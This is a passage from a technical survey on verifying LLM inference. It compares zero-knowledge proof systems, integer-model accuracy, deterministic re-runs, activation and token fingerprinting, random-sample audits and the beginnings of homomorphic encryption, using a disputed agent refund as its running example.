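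Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead ratio of about 72 across test runs and 94 under the heaviest load. The baseline is the GPU time of vLLM, a widely used model-serving program, running Maverick with 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8) on eight H100s. Anthropic summarizes the range as 70 to 95.

### Sable

Solberg's Sable, also from November 2026, covers more of the reply but doesn't hide the weights. Its main test model is Qwen2.5-32B, an open model that uses all of its 32.5 billion parameters for every token. The prover runs on one RTX PRO 6000, a GPU with 96 GB of memory.

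A Sable proof covers every generated token, the sampling rule and the stopping rule. Because it covers the stopping rule, a provider cannot pass off a truncated reply as complete. In the refund run, whoever picked the random number could choose between a payment and a refusal. Sable prevents the provider from making this choice by setting the sampling seed to a hash of a nonce sent by the client, the weight commitment, the prompt and the sampling settings. A provider could still refuse requests until it received a nonce that suited it, so Solberg suggests that clients count refused requests.

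The client must also have the whole input, including any system prompt. If the provider adds hidden text, the proof is about a different input and the client's check fails. This helps detect hidden prompts, but providers that want to keep their system prompts secret cannot use it.

| Tokens in one proof | Proving time | Overhead over Sable's own engine | Proof size | Verification on one CPU core |
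|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text of 4,096 | 92.5 s | 50 | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s |
| Four texts of 4,096 | 253.1 s | 45 | 239.0 MiB | 26.8 s |
| One text of 16,384 | 397.5 s | 41 | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s |

Proving four texts together took only 2.7 times as long as proving one, because the four share the work on the weights. A single text of 16,384 tokens took 1.6 times as long as the four shorter texts together, although the total number of tokens was the same. This is because each token in a language model draws on all the tokens before it, and the number of such pairs grows with the square of the text's length. Proofs with sampling at temperature 1 took about as long as proofs in which the model always chose the top-scoring token.

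Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little of the encoded weights at random positions. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct all the weights. This is harmless for an open model, but a company that served a closed model this way would eventually reveal its weights. The proofs also expose intermediate values, so a provider should not put different customers' requests into one proof.

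Solberg considers the current system suitable for auditors, who can download and check more than 100 megabytes. For ordinary clients, he plans a recursive proof, a short proof that the verifier's program accepted the long one. He has built and measured a circuit for the hash function it would need, but other components and the zero-knowledge layers don't exist yet.

### The integer model and its accuracy

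FlashProve and Sable both prove inference for an integer model, but providers normally serve floating-point models, whose results can change with the chip and the order of addition.

Before each matrix product in Sable, the program divides each row of numbers by a scale, rounds the results to whole numbers between −127 and 127, and records the scale. The scale is the smallest power of two that makes every number in the row fit. For the row (310, −1000, 45), a scale of 4 is too small, because 1000/4 is 250. A scale of 8 gives (39, −125, 6), which stands for (312, −1000, 48). The weights are whole numbers in the same range, so each entry of the product is a sum of whole numbers and is the same whatever order the terms are added in. The program rounds again only at fixed points, by fixed rules, and uses tables to look up the values of functions such as the exponential.

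These small errors add up over 64 layers. Solberg compared the integer model with the original 16-bit model and two common 8-bit versions. He measured their perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. He also tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

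| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | Perplexity | Same top token as the 16-bit model | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 5.151 | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| 8-bit floating point | 5.186 (+0.7%) | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| 8-bit integer (SmoothQuant) | 5.231 (+1.6%) | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Sable's integer model | 5.580 (+8.3%) | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

Solberg measured the 86.3% agreement on a fixed text, where a different choice at one position does not affect the next. When the models generate their own text, one different token affects every token after it, so longer replies will often diverge. Different wording can still lead to the same answer, which may be why the loss on GSM8K is only 0.6 points.

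On two newer models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the integer versions stayed within 1.7 points of the originals on both tests. Most of Qwen3-32B's drop on GSM8K came from a change in style. The integer version began 527 of its 1,319 answers with step-by-step musing, compared with 92 for the original, and answers in that style were correct less often. A user might notice this change even though the scores are close.

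Changing how the model's queries and keys are stored can recover some of the lost accuracy. These are two lists of numbers that the model compares to determine how much each earlier token matters. Storing them with 12 bits instead of 8 would remove 37% of the perplexity gap on Qwen2.5-32B, but Solberg estimates that it would add 30% to the proving time at 4,096 tokens and 68% at 16,384. On the Qwen3 models, dividing the existing precision better between queries and keys removed between a quarter and a half of the gap without adding proving time.

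FlashProve starts from a 4-bit release of Maverick's weights. It reports that the integer model's top token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. These rates are lower than Sable's 13.7%, but they come from a different model, and FlashProve's developers ran no task tests.

A provider who wants to prove replies with Sable has to generate them with the integer model. If it served the floating-point version, a single rounding difference could change a token and make an honest reply impossible to prove. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that such failures can leak information, since they depend on the model's hidden intermediate values. The integer model's speed is less of a problem. On the same GPU, Sable's engine generates 27.5 tokens per second for one user, slightly more than an FP8 version, and 79% of the FP8 rate for 32 users at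 once. However, it takes nearly three times as long to read the prompts.

The proof doesn't establish that the integer model closely matches the original. Even a small loss of precision can change behavior that MMLU and GSM8K don't measure, so an evaluator who wants her safety tests to apply to proved replies should run them on the integer model.

### What Lean checks and what testing checks

Constantin reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve. Because Claude's design choices can be hard to audit, the team used Lean to check the proofs of the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge.

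FlashProve also has two verifiers. Pogorelec explains that one is a slow reference version written in Lean, which provably accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The other, written in C++, is for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, but this doesn't guarantee that they always agree. Anthropic also does not promise that the technical paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Somebody has to read the Lean statements and compare them by hand, and the developers supply a visualizer to help.

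None of the prover has been formally verified. This matters more for secrecy than for soundness. A correct verifier rejects false proofs regardless of which program made them, but if a bug made the prover mask a value badly, the proof might still pass every check while revealing something about the weights.

Sable has no machine-checked proofs. Solberg proves its soundness by hand, and he tested it with forged proofs mostly on small models. He also looked for inputs on which the integer model is undefined, where an honest prover would have to stop. He found none in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 unusual sequences, but notes that someone who knows the weights could search for such an input.

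### Comparing the costs

| System | Statement proved | Model and context | Prover time | Overhead ratio and baseline | Proof size | Verifier time | Zero knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One forward pass | LLaMa-2-13B, 2,048 tokens | 803 s on an A100 | – | – | – | Yes |
| zkGPT | One forward pass | GPT-2 | 22 s on a 16-core CPU | – | – | – | Yes |
| NANOZK | One forward pass, layer by layer | GPT-2 scale | 43 s | – | 6.9 KB | 0.023 s | Yes |
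| DeepProve | Every generated token | GPT-2; Gemma 3 | 174; 86 tokens per minute | – | – | 1 to 3.7 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | One top-scoring token by default | Llama 4 Maverick, up to 1,024 tokens | 223 s for 24 requests on an H100 | 70 to 95, over vLLM with FP8 on eight H100s | 18.78 MB | 17 s on 24 threads | Yes |
| Sable | Every generated token, with sampling and stopping | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s on an RTX PRO 6000 | 50, over its own integer engine; about 90, over SGLang with FP8 | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s on one core | No |

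Sable's ratio of 50 and FlashProve's 70 to 95 use different baselines, so the lower ratio does not show that Sable is more efficient. Sable's engine takes 1.86 seconds to do the work that takes 92.5 seconds to prove. SGLang, another program for serving models, does the same work with FP8 in about one second, which would raise Sable's ratio to about 90 for the same proof.

A slow baseline can also make a proof's overhead look small. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, Sable's ratio is only 17 because its engine generates text with this model very slowly, at 201 milliseconds per token. If the baseline includes only reading the 4,096 tokens, the ratio is 41.

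The ratio of proving time to serving time also depends on the length of the reply. A model processes a prompt's tokens in parallel but generates a reply one token at a time, which is much slower. The proof treats both kinds of token alike, so proving time depends almost entirely on the total length. Song describes FlashProve's baseline as the time for reading text, while Sable's includes 16 generated tokens. For Qwen2.5-32B with a prompt of 4,096 tokens and a reply of 512, Solberg's measurements imply about 20 seconds of ordinary serving for a single user, but only 2.4 seconds of GPU time per user when the engine serves 32 at once. If the proving time grows in proportion to length, the proof would take about 104 seconds, or about 5 times the serving time for a single user and 43 times the GPU time per user with 32 users.

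Solberg offers a comparison that avoids the baseline by dividing the proving time by the number of parameters and tokens:

cost = proving time / (active parameters × tokens)

For zkLLM this comes to 803 / (13 billion × 2,048), or about 30 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). FlashProve takes 0.56 picoseconds and Sable between 0.48 and 0.75 on Qwen2.5-32B. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Sable takes between 3.4 and 6.3, partly because its prover must handle all 30.5 billion weights in the commitment even though each token uses only a tenth of them. These figures don't account for differences in hardware or in what the proofs cover. Sable's GPU has 3.5 times as many processing cores as the one used for zkLLM. FlashProve includes zero knowledge but works with short texts, which require less computation per token.

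Even so, proofs have improved enough since 2024 to change the common judgment that their overhead is prohibitive. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) made that judgment of existing proof systems. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described zero-knowledge verification as "thousands of times slower" than ordinary inference, citing zkLLM. That was reasonable for zkLLM, which took 803 seconds to prove a forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The pass itself takes roughly 53 trillion arithmetic operations, which an A100 can do in well under a second.

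The November results bring the ratio below 100 for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, so "thousands of times" is out of date. Proving every request would still be "prohibitive" for a provider, since it would take dozens of times as much GPU capacity as serving them. The computation required is now modest for an auditor who needs proofs of a few disputed requests.

### The cost of an agent run with 50 calls

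Agents make many model calls, so their proofs cost more than those for a single chatbot reply. Solberg prices a proof of 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents, based on a public rental price of 2.50 dollars per GPU-hour. For an agent run with 50 calls of 4,096 tokens each, the costs are:

- Proving: 50 × 92.5 seconds, or about 77 GPU-minutes
- Price: 50 × 6.4 cents, or 3.20 dollars
- Verification: 50 × 18.8 seconds, or about 16 minutes on one CPU core
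- Storage: 50 × 134.8 MiB, or about 7 gigabytes

Running the 50 calls on Sable's own engine would take about 93 seconds and cost less than seven cents. The proofs would be expensive for a routine task but cheap for a run that moved a large sum of money. The refund run made only two model calls, so even at 4,096 tokens each its proofs would cost about 13 cents. The provider can make the proofs after the run and spread them over several GPUs, so they don't have to delay the agent.

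The estimate is optimistic about input length, because an agent usually sends the model everything that has happened so far, so its inputs grow from call to call. With 16,384 tokens per call, 50 proofs would take about 5.5 GPU-hours and cost about 14 dollars. A single text of about 32,000 tokens exceeds the memory of Solberg's GPU, and long agent runs can easily produce more.

Proving the calls separately also repeats work, since each call contains most of the previous one. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) instead proves the transcript of an agent's run all at once. Proving one run of a coding assistant took 99.74 seconds, and verifying the proof took 0.28 seconds. The proving time depends on the model and the length of the run, so it isn't directly comparable with the 77 minutes above.

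The $3.20 figure also applies only to models with open weights. FlashProve could keep a closed model's weights secret, and it could prove 50 requests of 1,024 tokens in about eight minutes on an H100 with full batches. However, by default it would confirm only one output token per request, or 50 in total, and 1,024 tokens is a very short context for an agent.

Solberg's price excludes some one-time work, such as committing to the weights and compiling software, which takes about 24 minutes on each new machine. The proofs also cover only the model calls, not what happens between them. If the shop's software inserts a database result into the prompt, the proof shows only that the model processed that text correctly. Solberg notes that a client should accept such text as part of the input only if she can check where it came from.

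## Cheaper checks: re-running, activation fingerprints and random samples

A verifier who has the model's weights can check a call without a cryptographic proof by running the model again and comparing the results. This is usually faster than the original call, because she already has the reply and can put the whole text through the model in one pass instead of generating it token by token. Karvonen and colleagues note that such a pass often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as generation does. Besides the weights, she needs the complete prompt, including any hidden instructions, and the random seed if she wants to check the sampling. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this for an open model. For a closed model, only the provider or an auditor it trusts with the weights can do it.

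### Making a re-run match exactly

Rounding differences can make two correct runs of the same call produce different results, so an exact comparison only works if the verifier can reproduce the rounding. The main obstacle is that servers process requests in batches of varying size, which can change the rounding.

A kernel is a GPU program for one operation, such as a matrix product. If a kernel has to add up 100 numbers for each request, it can give each core of the chip a whole sum when the batch is large. In a small batch, that would leave most cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum into five sums of 20 and combine them at the end. This is faster but changes the rounding.

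A batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which rules out some faster methods. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, three operations need such kernels: matrix multiplication, a normalization step, and attention, in which the model combines information from earlier tokens.

The best-known estimate is that this method reduces throughput by about 20%. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, gives this figure for the Thinking Machines kernels of 2025. It seems to cover only the matrix multiplication kernel, because a complete test run in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* slowed from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) puts that slowdown at 61.5% and reports an average of 34.35% for its own version. In 50 trials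 with that version, each test prompt produced the same output every time, while one prompt had produced 18 different outputs under the normal settings. LMSYS still recommended the mode mainly for debugging.

Customers who don't need reproducible results may also get slower service because of those who do. *LLM-42* (2026) tested a batch of 11 requests in which only one required a reproducible result. All 11 had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%.

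Later work reports much smaller slowdowns. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026) describes two attention kernels that add numbers in the same order, so a server can switch between them without changing the result. It calls the overhead negligible during text generation. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed in *Detent* that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the serving program chooses between kernels according to the batch. Their system fixes the few values that this choice depends on. On two models with 30 and 70 billion parameters, it takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as the normal settings. The deterministic modes built into the serving programs vLLM and SGLang take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

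Detent needs tuning for each kind of traffic, and it can take about four times as long with settings made for the wrong kind. Like other batch-invariant methods, it doesn't help an auditor whose chips differ from the provider's.

### Recording the batch size instead

Cankaya avoids special kernels altogether. Ordinary serving software usually gives identical results when the batch size and the rest of the setup stay the same. In these tests, the number of other requests in the batch could change a result, but their contents never did. The provider can therefore keep its fast kernels if it records the following:

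- the GPU model
- the exact weights, in the format it serves
- how it divides the model among several GPUs
- the software versions, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at each pass through the model

Only the batch size changes during service, so the provider needs to record one whole number per pass. If the server reads prompts and generates text in the same pass, the provider must also record the lengths of the requests. For later comparison, the provider can store a hash of one set of values from deep in the model, since a change in almost any earlier step would alter them.

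The auditor doesn't need the same GPU either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces every rounding step of several NVIDIA chips. In a test on the attention part of Qwen3-4B with a 4,000-token text, all 71 million intermediate values matched those from the GPU exactly. The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models or chips from other manufacturers. A few kernels for compressed weights add numbers in whatever order the cores finish, so even two identical runs can differ. In the tests, this affected one large model, Kimi-K2-Thinking.

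With exact matching, rounding errors are useful evidence because they depend on the chip, the software and the batch size. The results could reveal that a provider secretly added requests to a batch. Cankaya has in mind agreements between rival states to restrict AI development, under which inspectors would look for hidden computation. Batch-invariant kernels would remove this evidence by making the results independent of the batch size.

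An exact match shows that the recorded weights and input produce the recorded output. In the refund run, re-running the computation would expose a smaller model or an altered reply, but not a false price in the order lookup.

### Two servers and a referee

In refereed delegation, a customer who cannot run the model herself gives the same job to two servers. If they return the same answer, she accepts it. If they disagree, she can find out which one is wrong by repeating only a tiny part of the work.

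1. Each server commits to all its intermediate results with a Merkle tree.
2. The referee, who may be the customer, asks both servers for their result halfway through the computation.
3. If the two results match, the first error must be in the second half. If they differ, it is in the first half.
4. The referee repeats this with the half that contains the error until a single step remains. The servers agree on what went into this step but not on what came out.
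5. The referee computes the step and rejects the server that got it wrong.

A 500-token reply from a model with 64 layers takes 32,000 layer computations. Repeatedly halving the range in dispute finds the disputed computation in at most 15 rounds, and the servers can then narrow the dispute to one operation within that layer. Both servers need the weights, but the referee needs only the numbers that go into the disputed operation, which she checks against the commitments.

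At least one server must be honest. If both return the same wrong answer, there is no dispute and the customer accepts it. Honest servers must also get exactly the same results, or the search may end at a harmless rounding difference. Verde, a refereed-delegation system for machine learning published in 2025, therefore includes a library of reproducible operations. Song reports that this library slows 32-bit inference on a single GPU by 58 to 98%. He also points out that refereed delegation doesn't suit a company that keeps its weights private, since there is no independent second server.

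### Activation fingerprints

Fingerprinting methods compare activations, the internal values a model computes for each token, and flag only differences too large to come from variations in rounding. A single layer produces thousands of activations per token, so sending them all would be impractical, and the provider sends a compact summary instead.

TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues published in 2025, works as follows.

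1. The provider takes the activations from the model's last hidden layer and keeps the 128 largest, along with their positions.
2. It encodes the positions and values as a polynomial, which takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens.
3. The verifier puts the prompt and reply through her own copy of the model and finds the largest activations there.
4. She compares them with the values encoded in the polynomial and rejects the reply if the differences exceed a threshold.

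TOPLOC uses one threshold for all models, and Karvonen and colleagues found that this misses small deviations such as quantization. When they instead fitted a detector to each model, they could detect 4-bit weights from the same fingerprints after relatively few tokens.

Their own method, Activation-DiFR, replaces the 128 largest values with a few random combinations of all the activations. The provider and verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P. If a is the provider's list of activations and â is the verifier's, they compute

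f = Pa and f̂ = Pâ

and the verifier measures the distance between the two fingerprints,

d = ‖f − f̂‖₂

which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Random combinations of this kind roughly preserve distances, so two lists of activations that are far apart usually have fingerprints that are far apart too.

In a small example with four activations, P could have the rows (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). If the verifier's activations are (4, 2, 6, 0), her fingerprint is (6, 4). An honest provider with a different chip might get activations of (4.02, 1.98, 6.02, 0.02), so its fingerprint would be (6.02, 4.02), about 0.03 from hers. A provider with compressed weights might get (4.4, 1.8, 5.6, 0.4), so its fingerprint would be (6.1, 3.9), about 0.14 from hers. A threshold of 0.05 would accept the first provider and reject the second.

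Karvonen and colleagues measured detection by AUC, a score for how well a test separates faulty runs from honest ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They counted only settings that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest runs. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from just two output tokens.

The fingerprints add little data. One test used Qwen3-30B-A3B with an 8-bit cache, which takes less memory to store the values that the model keeps for earlier tokens. When the provider and verifier had the same type of GPU, the fingerprints needed about 0.3 bytes per token to reach an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.6 for TOPLOC. When one had an A100 and the other an H200, the fingerprints needed 7.25 bytes per token to reach the same AUC, compared with 32 for TOPLOC.

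Activation fingerprints don't show that the model generated the text. A provider could write any reply, run it through the correct model and send a valid fingerprint. In the refund run, somebody could replace the refund request with a refusal, and the refusal's fingerprint would pass. The provider would save little money this way, because it would still have to run the correct model. Fingerprints are therefore better at detecting the use of a cheaper model than deliberate changes to a reply.

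### Checking the choice of tokens

Token-DiFR, from the same researchers, checks the sampling as well. It needs no fingerprints, only the reply and the seed. It assumes a common sampling method in which the software uses the seed to generate a random number gᵢ for each possible token i. It adds this number, multiplied by the temperature T, to the model's score ℓᵢ and picks the token with the highest total:

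zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ

The verifier generates the same random numbers and computes the totals with her own copy of the model. She then subtracts the total for the token in the provider's reply from her highest total. The difference is zero if the provider chose her highest-scoring token. Suppose the token that opens a refund request has a total of 12.31 and the token that opens a refusal has 12.30. If the provider chose the refusal, the difference is only 0.01, which rounding could explain. If it chose a token with a total of 9.10, the difference is 3.21, which rounding is much less likely to explain. The verifier caps very large differences, averages them over many tokens and compares the average with results from honest runs.

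With a shared seed, honest runs produce the same token more than 98% of the time. A slightly wrong setup often still matches on more than 95% of tokens, so this method needs much more text than activation fingerprints do to tell the two apart.

| Deviation | Tokens needed by Token-DiFR | Tokens needed by Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | Up to 300 | 2 to 4 |
| 8-bit cache | 1,000 to 5,000 | About 4 for Llama 3.1 8B; 16 to 20 for Qwen3-30B-A3B |
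| Wrong seed | 100 to 500 | Cannot detect it |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand; unreliable for Qwen3-30B-A3B on mixed hardware | Cannot detect it |

Providers would have to let customers set the seed and disclose how they sample. At temperature zero the seed doesn't matter, so customers of open models can already make spot checks. But a dishonest provider could treat requests at temperature zero better than the rest.

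A verifier without the seed can still measure how probable the provider's tokens are under her model. Detecting deviations such as quantization this way takes about five to ten times as many samples as it does with the seed. Karvonen and colleagues also showed that a provider could adjust the temperature to make the average look normal.

### Why small deviations pass

A verifier has to set the threshold high enough to accept honest providers, so any deviation that looks like ordinary rounding will pass. A wider range of honest setups makes the problem worse. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the basic version of Token-DiFR could not detect a temperature of 1.1 when the provider and verifier used different chips, one an A100 and the other an H200. When they used the same chips and software, it detected the temperature after a few thousand tokens.

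The threshold also depends on what counts as honest. For the same model, a correct implementation in Hugging Face Transformers differed from vLLM about as much as an 8-bit cache did. Karvonen and colleagues left the Transformers implementation out of their main comparison, but they think users should decide whether such a difference is acceptable.

Averaging over more text helps detect a small fault that affects all of the output, but it can hide a rare one. The researchers simulated a bug that, at 1% of positions, picked randomly between the two highest-scoring tokens, regardless of their scores. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on mixed hardware, the average score did not reveal the bug, but a calculation that gave more weight to rare, large differences did. They therefore recommend using several detectors at once.

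A single token can decide what an agent does, but an average over 5,000 tokens is evidence about the whole batch and would barely change if one reply's refund were replaced with a refusal. The verifier could check the deciding token separately. If the provider's token had a much lower total than hers, she would have good reason to suspect tampering, but if the two totals were nearly tied, she could not tell tampering from rounding.

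### Committing first and proving random parts

A customer without access to the weights needs some form of proof, but it doesn't have to cover the whole computation. The provider can commit to the intermediate values of the whole run and then prove only randomly chosen parts. It must commit before it learns which parts it must prove, because otherwise it could compute only those parts correctly. For the same reason, a verifier who checks a matrix product must keep her random numbers secret until she has the answer.

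Suppose a share s of the work is faulty. A random sample misses the fault with probability 1 − s, and k independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. The chance of detection is therefore

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If a tenth of the work is faulty, checking 50 random samples has a 99.5% chance of detecting it. If only a hundredth is faulty, the chance falls to 39%, and reaching 99.5% takes more than 500 samples.

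The formula doesn't include the total amount of work, so a larger service can re-run a smaller fraction of its work. Cankaya applies sampling to whole requests. If a provider misreports one request in a thousand, re-running 3,200 randomly chosen requests has a 96% chance of exposing at least one false report. The arithmetic would keep about three server processors busy for a day if the model uses 100 billion parameters per token and each request has 6,000 tokens. Imitating a GPU's rounding would probably require at least ten times as many processors.

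The formula gives every step equal weight. One faulty step in a thousand may decide whether a customer gets a refund, but checking 50 steps at random would catch it only about 5% of the time.

### Seal, Then Sample

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides a model call into chunks, most of them half a layer. The provider commits to the values at every boundary between chunks. Random numbers then select a few chunks, and the provider proves that each one correctly turns its input values into its output values. The provider also always proves the first and last chunks, which connect the computation to the customer's prompt and the reply.

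They tried different sample sizes on one run of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 47 chunks. The random chunks are chosen from the 45 between the first and last. The provider never proves the same chunk twice, so the chance of finding a single faulty chunk among those 45 is the number of random chunks divided by 45.

| Random chunks proved | Chance of finding one faulty chunk | Time to commit and prove | Proof size |
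|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 62.5 s | 75.5 KiB |
| 2 | 4.4% | 159.1 s | 1.25 MiB |
| 5 | 11.1% | 276.8 s | 1.77 MiB |
| 10 | 22.2% | 324.7 s | 5.08 MiB |
| All 45 | 100% | 1,256.1 s | 25.98 MiB |

The largest test used Llama-2-70B, with 163 chunks and a limit of eight tokens of text. The provider proved the first and last chunks and three random ones. This took 1,259 seconds on a CPU server with 2 TB of memory, and a verifier without the weights checked the 4.34 MiB proof in 46.3 seconds. Before that, running the model in whole-number arithmetic took 13.5 hours because the software for that step was slow.

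Checking three chunks out of 161 gives a 1.9% chance of finding a single faulty one. Repeated audits raise the chance only if the same fault occurs each time, and it then takes 37 audits to reach 50% and 160 to reach 95%. Lim and Yong calculate that with so few samples, a fine would have to exceed about 54 times the gain from cheating to deter a provider, even if every request were audited.

The proving time depends mainly on the weights, so several requests can share a proof. Proving twelve short requests to TinyLlama together took 181.9 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for one. But the requests in a shared proof share one random sample, so the customers do not get twelve independent chances of detection.

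The random numbers must come from outside the provider, after it has committed. If the provider derives them from its own commitment, it can keep making new commitments until one gives a sample that suits it. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2. Lim and Yong therefore want an independent service to register exactly one commitment per request before anybody draws the sample. Their library supports this order, but the service doesn't exist yet.

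Two other systems from 2026 also check only part of a committed run. The March framework by Anchuri and colleagues relies on trace separation, the observation that models that behave differently produce clearly different intermediate values. The provider commits to these values with a Merkle tree and reveals a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. This is much faster than a cryptographic proof of the arithmetic, but its security depends on a statistical property of the models. TensorCommitments, by Baser and colleagues, combines lightweight commitments with partial checks. Lim and Yong caution that a committed run can contain errors outside the part the verifier checks, as in their own system.

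### FlashProve-Next

Song's FlashProve-Next applies random sampling to the floating-point model that a provider already serves. It is designed to keep the weights, hidden prompts and hidden reasoning secret.

1. The provider commits once to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule, and to limits on the rounding error of each operation.
2. While the model writes a reply, the serving software records the inputs and outputs of its operations.
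3. After the reply, the provider commits to this record, and random numbers select blocks of the computation. Blocks that take more work are more likely to come up.
4. For each selected block, the proof recomputes the result from the recorded input and shows that the recorded output is within the rounding limit.

Each check starts from the recorded input, so rounding differences don't build up from layer to layer. The proof also checks randomly selected tokens against the sampling rule.

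The guarantee applies only when the faulty share reaches a public threshold, which is 0.5 by default. Song states that a provider could skip just under half of the work, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, in every reply and still be accepted. The samples would often catch a much smaller faulty share. By the sampling formula, if a tenth of the work were faulty, 105 samples would miss it about once in 64,000 attempts. But a provider that generates its own random numbers can retry in private, so the guarantee has to allow for a huge number of attempts.

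The default settings allow for 2⁶⁴ attempts. If half of the work is faulty, 105 samples all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so the chance that any attempt succeeds is at most 2⁻⁴¹. The system takes 105 samples from each of three groups (work on the prompt, work on the generated tokens, and the choice of tokens), for a total of 315. Lowering the threshold for faulty work from half to 0.1 would require 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the proving work.

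Song chose 0.5 because the usual ways of saving money affect most of a run. In a test on Qwen3-0.6B, compressing the weights to 4 bits made 68% of the work faulty, or 100% if work that depended on a faulty block is included. Detecting the replacement of only a few tokens is outside the system's stated goals. FlashProve-Next would therefore be a reasonable way to check whether the shop's provider had switched models, but a weak way to check whether somebody had changed the single token that opened the refund request.

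Its proofs are still slow to generate. A complete proof with 315 samples for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, took 3,878 seconds to generate on a consumer GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the reply. The proof was 150 MB and took 12 seconds to verify. A later version needs only 153 samples because the random numbers come from outside after the provider has committed. On a larger GPU, it took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as the reply, to generate an 8 MiB proof that took 10.8 seconds to verify. Song also proved a reply from a model with 4 billion parameters, but with only six samples, far too few for the stated guarantee.

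These ratios are no better than FlashProve's and Sable's for complete proofs of much larger models, though the baselines differ. To limit the computation, Song proposes proving at most 1% of replies, chosen at random, which would take about as much computation as serving all of them. Recording the intermediate values also reduced throughput by 1% to 13% in tests on Qwen3-4B.

### An exact integer model or the floating-point run

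FlashProve, Sable and *Seal, Then Sample* all prove statements about a whole-number version of a model. Song objects that providers don't normally run this version. A proof about it may therefore not match the reply a customer wants to check. Lim and Yong accept this limitation, writing that proving a later whole-number run doesn't show that the original floating-point run took place.

Converting a model to whole-number arithmetic can also ruin its output. An early converted version of TinyLlama kept too little precision in the values passed from layer to layer and wrote nonsense, yet a proof of that version could have been valid. After the fix, the whole-number model chose the same top token as the original at about 85% of 334,705 positions, and its perplexity rose from 11.94 to 12.95.

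Using whole numbers lets the prover and verifier agree on exactly one correct result. A proof about floating-point numbers has to accept a range of results, and small errors within that range may add up to something important. Lim and Yong cite Zamir, who constructed networks in which small deviations at each layer can steer the final output. A run is therefore not guaranteed to be correct just because every layer is approximately correct, though networks built for this purpose don't show that ordinary language models are equally vulnerable.

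Song's own measurements show that the accepted range can be large. In long texts, a model gives most earlier tokens very little weight, and leaving them out changes the result no more than rounding might. A provider that knew exactly which tokens to leave out could save 12 to 15% of the computation at 4,096 tokens and 52 to 55% at 32,768. Recording one more value per token in each part of the attention computation reduces these savings to 6 to 8% and 33 to 37%.

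The rounding limits can also be too strict for an honest provider. With a default setting of PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, 2,268 of 3,024 results in one test fell outside the limits. The provider has to change this setting to produce valid floating-point proofs, and the change reduces throughput by 1 to 3%.

Song's main objection is much weaker if the provider serves the whole-number model to its customers, as Sable is designed to do. The proof then describes the run that produced the reply, but the provider loses some accuracy and has to change its service. A company that won't make that change can use sampled floating-point checks to show that it isn't routinely substituting a cheaper model. For a dispute about one refund, the customer would need an exact re-run or a complete proof, because a single wrong token could have decided the refund.

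## Fully homomorphic encryption: what it hides and what it leaves unverified

Proofs, re-runs and fingerprints let the provider read the customer's prompt. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) hides it, because the provider computes only on encrypted data and only the customer can decrypt the result. Gentry introduced the first FHE scheme in 2009.

### Calculating with encrypted bits

In 2010, van Dijk, Gentry, Halevi and Vaikuntanathan published a scheme that uses only whole numbers. The secret key is a large odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, the client picks a random whole number q and a small random number e and computes

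c = pq + 2e + m

To decrypt c, she divides it by p and looks at the remainder, 2e + m. An even remainder means m is 0, and an odd one means m is 1.

Take p = 1001, which is far too small for real use. With q = 5 and e = 3, the bit 1 becomes 5 × 1001 + 6 + 1 = 5012. With q = 7 and e = 4, the same bit becomes 7 × 1001 + 8 + 1 = 7016. A server that has only these two numbers can add and multiply them:

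- 5012 + 7016 = 12,028 = 12 × 1001 + 16. The remainder is even, so the sum decrypts to 0.
- 5012 × 7016 = 35,164,192 = 35,129 × 1001 + 63. The remainder is odd, so the product decrypts to 1.

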